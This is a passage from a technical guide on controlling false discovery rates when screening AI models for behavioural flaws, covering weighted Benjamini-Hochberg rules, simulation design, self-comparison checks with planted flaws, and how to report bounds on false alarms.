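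The 2,000 weights add up to 2,800, an average of 1.4. On a model without flaws, the FDR is therefore 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07. As with BH, the FDR does not depend on how strong the flaws are, but here it does depend on which probes have them. With 100 flaws, the FDR is 0.0625 if all of them are in severe probes and 0.0675 if none are.

The second rule has an FDR of only 0.05 on a model without flaws, because it adds nothing unless BH has already flagged something. But if the model has 100 obvious flaws, none of them severe, the rule raises about four false alarms among the ordinary probes and three among the severe ones, and its FDR is about 0.066. Step 5 gives a bound for this rule, because every flagged probe has p_i/w_i at or below αR/m, where R is the length of the final list, and a higher p-value never lengthens the list. Applying the proof for self-consistent rules to p_i/w_i again gives an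 upper bound of 0.07.

Under arbitrary dependence, the bound for both rules is 0.07 × 8.18, or about 0.57.

The team can restore the 0.05 guarantee for independent tests by dividing all the weights by 1.4, so that they average one. Severe probes then have a weight of 2.14 and the others 0.71. This is the weighted BH procedure that Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006) proposed in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*. Weighted p-values with an average weight of one are also compound p-values, but the team knows each probe's weight, so it doesn't need the looser bound that Barber and Samworth proved for compound p-values.

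The weights must not depend on the p-values. In an extreme example, a team could give the probe with the smallest p-value a weight of 2,000 and all the others a weight of zero. The weights still average one, but the rule flags that probe whenever its p-value is at most 0.05, and with 2,000 harmless probes the smallest p-value is almost certain to be that low. Rating severity after reading the failed answers is a milder form of the same mistake.

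Genovese and colleagues intended large weights for hypotheses that earlier evidence suggests are real effects. They found that poorly chosen weights reduce power only slightly, as long as the weights are not too large. Weighting by severity does not fit that purpose, because a severe flaw is not more likely to be real. Suppose that 20 of 100 obvious flaws are in severe probes. Plain BH flags about 21 severe probes, of which about one is a false alarm. With the corrected weights, about 22 are flagged and about two are false alarms, so the share of false alarms roughly doubles, to nearly 10%.

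In return, the team finds more of the weaker severe flaws. With a list of about 105 flags, plain BH catches 38% of the flaws that a single test at 0.05 would catch 80% of the time. The weighted rule catches 48% of such flaws in severe probes and 34% in the others. This may be a good trade if people check every severe flag before anyone acts on it. A team that mainly wants to avoid false alarms about severe harm should instead put the weights into the error rate, as in the weighted FDR described earlier, or run BH separately on the 400 severe probes.

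### Simulating the rule

In each run of a simulation, the team generates m p-values, knowing which nulls are true, applies the function from step 1 and records the FDP. The average over many runs estimates the FDR for one configuration. The rules examined so far fail in different places, so the simulation should cover at least these configurations:

| Configuration | A rule whose problem it can reveal |
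|---|---|
| No flaws | One cutoff of 0.001 for 2,000 probes |
| Obvious flaws, for several values of m0 | BH with doubled cutoffs beyond rank 50 |
| Some obvious flaws and many undetectable ones | The doubled rule with a cap on its cutoffs |
| Weak flaws | An intermediate rule that the team tuned on obvious flaws |
| Null p-values that rise and fall together | Storey's rule with λ = 0.5 |
| A common factor that affects nulls and flaws differently | BH itself |

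In one-sided tests, a common factor that raises every test statistic cannot reveal a problem with BH, because the p-values then satisfy PRDS, a condition under which BH controls the FDR. The factor should instead lower the test statistics of the probes with flaws when it raises those of the nulls, as in Lei's examples. For a weighted rule, the team should also vary which probes have the flaws.

The simulation should use uniform null p-values, even if the team's own tests are more conservative. With 50 answers per probe and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, the first severity rule, with its original weights, flags something in only about 2.3% of screens of a harmless model. Simulating these tests would make the rule look safe, but it would flag harmless models more often if the team later switched to tests with nearly uniform null p-values.

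On a model without flaws, the FDP of each run is either 0 or 1, so the standard error of the estimated FDR is the square root of FDR × (1 − FDR)/runs. With an FDR of 0.05 and 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.002, which is small enough to distinguish 0.07 from 0.05. Separating 0.052 from 0.05 by three standard errors takes about 107,000 runs. Configurations with many obvious flaws need fewer runs because the FDP varies less. With 100 such flaws, 10,000 runs of BH give a standard error of about 0.0002.

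The highest estimate in a large grid of configurations is usually too high. If a rule has an FDR of exactly 0.05 in each of 50 configurations, and the team simulates each one 10,000 times, the highest of the 50 estimates will average about 0.055. The team should rerun the configurations with the highest estimates, using new random numbers, before it rejects the rule.

A single configuration with an FDR clearly above α disproves a rule's guarantee, but configurations below α cannot prove it, however many the team checks, because the FDR may exceed α in one they did not check. Simulations supported BH for correlated two-sided normal tests for two decades before Dobriban published a counterexample.

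The excess is hard to detect even in that counterexample. Dobriban divided the possible values of the common factor into 1,000 equally likely ranges and drew one value from each, so that rare values appeared in the right proportion. After 100 rounds, the standard error was 0.0001, small enough to detect the excess of about 0.0004, but after ten rounds it would have been about 0.0003, which is too large.

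### Running the screen where the truth is known

Simulated null p-values are valid by construction, so a simulation can't show whether the team's real tests produce valid ones. To check this, the team can draw two independent sets of answers from one model, label them "old" and "new", and run the whole screen on them, including the judge and any filters. Every flag is then a false alarm, because both sets came from the same model.

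One comparison without flags is weak evidence about the rule, since a rule that raises false alarms in half of all such screens would pass half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% would take 59 comparisons in a row without flags. The individual p-values are more informative. If 2,000 p-values are valid and independent, about 100 or fewer should be at or below 0.05, and 150 would point to a faulty test.

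Screens for model features need the same check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, warns that methods for comparing models can wrongly report that a feature exists in only one of them. It recommends treating such features as hypotheses that need further validation.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A crosscoder describes two models with a single set of features and measures how strongly each feature contributes to each model. The relative strength is near 0.5 for a feature that both models have and close to 0 or 1 for a feature that only one has. For the identical copies, the features meant to capture differences all had values between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked specific to one copy.

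Comparing a model with itself is an easier test than comparing sampled answers, because identical models produce identical activations on the same text and no sampling noise can look like a difference. The test also covers only the configuration without flaws. When Kassem and colleagues compared base models with fine-tuned versions, they selected the three features with the most extreme values each time. Usually only the first affected the behaviour they were studying. A report that listed all three as causes would then have been wrong about two of them, although the method had passed the self-comparison.

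The team therefore also needs tests with planted flaws. It can start from a self-comparison and replace a fifth of the "new" answers in, say, 100 probes with failing answers. The other 1,900 nulls remain true, so the team can calculate the FDP directly. Planting flaws with an instruction that changes the model's behaviour is a poor way to count false alarms, because the instruction can also affect other probes, as the personas did in the experiments of Pope and colleagues. The team can vary the number and strength of the planted flaws to repeat much of the simulation with its real prompts and judge.

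The planted flaws should be about as weak as the ones the team hopes to find. Pope and colleagues measured how well a validated hypothesis separates two models by taking one response from each and checking how often the scores rank them correctly, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The average was 94% for the planted personas, but the averages for the three real changes they studied ranged from 58% to 74%, depending on the change and the prompts. A pipeline that finds every persona may still miss changes of this size.

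After the real screen, the team can test the flagged probes again with new prompts and answers, as Madras and colleagues did for DISCO. Retesting 105 flagged probes with 200 new answers each takes 21,000 answers, compared with 100,000 for a first screen with 50 answers per probe. A false alarm gets a new p-value above 0.5 about half the time, so the team can apply Storey's estimator to the new p-values. If four of them are above 0.5, the estimate is (1 + 4)/0.5 = 10 false alarms among the 105 flagged probes. People should judge the new answers, because the original judge might repeat its mistakes.

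### What to report

A reader needs to know how many hypotheses the team tested, the exact rule, the level α, any weights and when the team fixed them, and what dependence it assumed. The choice of rule alone can considerably change the list of rejected hypotheses. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis of Multiple Test Procedures Under Dependence*, Karabatsos (2025) applied several procedures at level 0.05 to 28,679 p-values from a survey of American students. BH rejected 26,646 null hypotheses, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure 25,764 and Bonferroni 23,895.

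The report should also list everything the team tested, including hypotheses it later dropped. Karabatsos points out that a researcher can manipulate the FDR by adding nulls that are obviously false. Suppose a team tests 2,000 harmless behaviours together with 100 attacks it already knows will work. BH at 0.05 flags the 100 attacks and about five harmless behaviours, so the FDR is below 0.05. If the team publishes only the new findings, all of them are false. Planted flaws would have the same effect, so the team has to remove them before the real screen.

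Since the FDR is an average over repeated screens, the report should include a bound on the FDP of this particular list. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion*, provide one for independent, valid null p-values. With 95% confidence, the number of false alarms among the k smallest p-values is at most

2.16 × (1 + m × p_(k)), rounded down,

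for every k at once, where p_(k) is the k-th smallest p-value. For an error probability δ other than 5%, the constant is log(1/δ)/log(1 + log(1/δ)). Because the bound holds for all k together, the team can choose a list after seeing the results. Su's inequality also allows positive dependence between the true nulls, but at 95% confidence it permits an FDP of up to 20 times the level, which is useless at α = 0.05.

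Katsevich and Ramdas also derived a version for knockoffs, with a constant of about 4.5, and applied it to a genetic study of blood platelet counts. The original analysis reported 1,460 regions of the genome at an FDR of 0.1. The bound shows with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the top 813 regions are real associations.

For example, suppose the team runs the corrected severity rule on its 2,000 probes and the tests are independent. The resulting list has 105 flags, 22 of them severe. The 60 smallest p-values are at or below 0.0001, and the 98 smallest are at or below 0.0015. All 98 of these probes are on the list.

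| Flags | Calculation | False alarms, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60 smallest p-values | 2.16 × (1 + 0.2) = 2.6 | 2 |
| 98 smallest p-values | 2.16 × (1 + 3) = 8.6 | 8 |
| All 105 flags | 8 + 7 | 15 |
| 22 severe flags, 18 of them among the top 60 | 2 + 4 | 6 |

The last two rows count every flag outside the smaller group as a possible false alarm. The team can report with 95% confidence that at most 15 of its 105 flags are false, and at most 6 of the 22 severe ones. The calculated limit is never below two, so it is uninformative for a list of only one or two flags. For a list that short, the team can use the Bonferroni cutoff.
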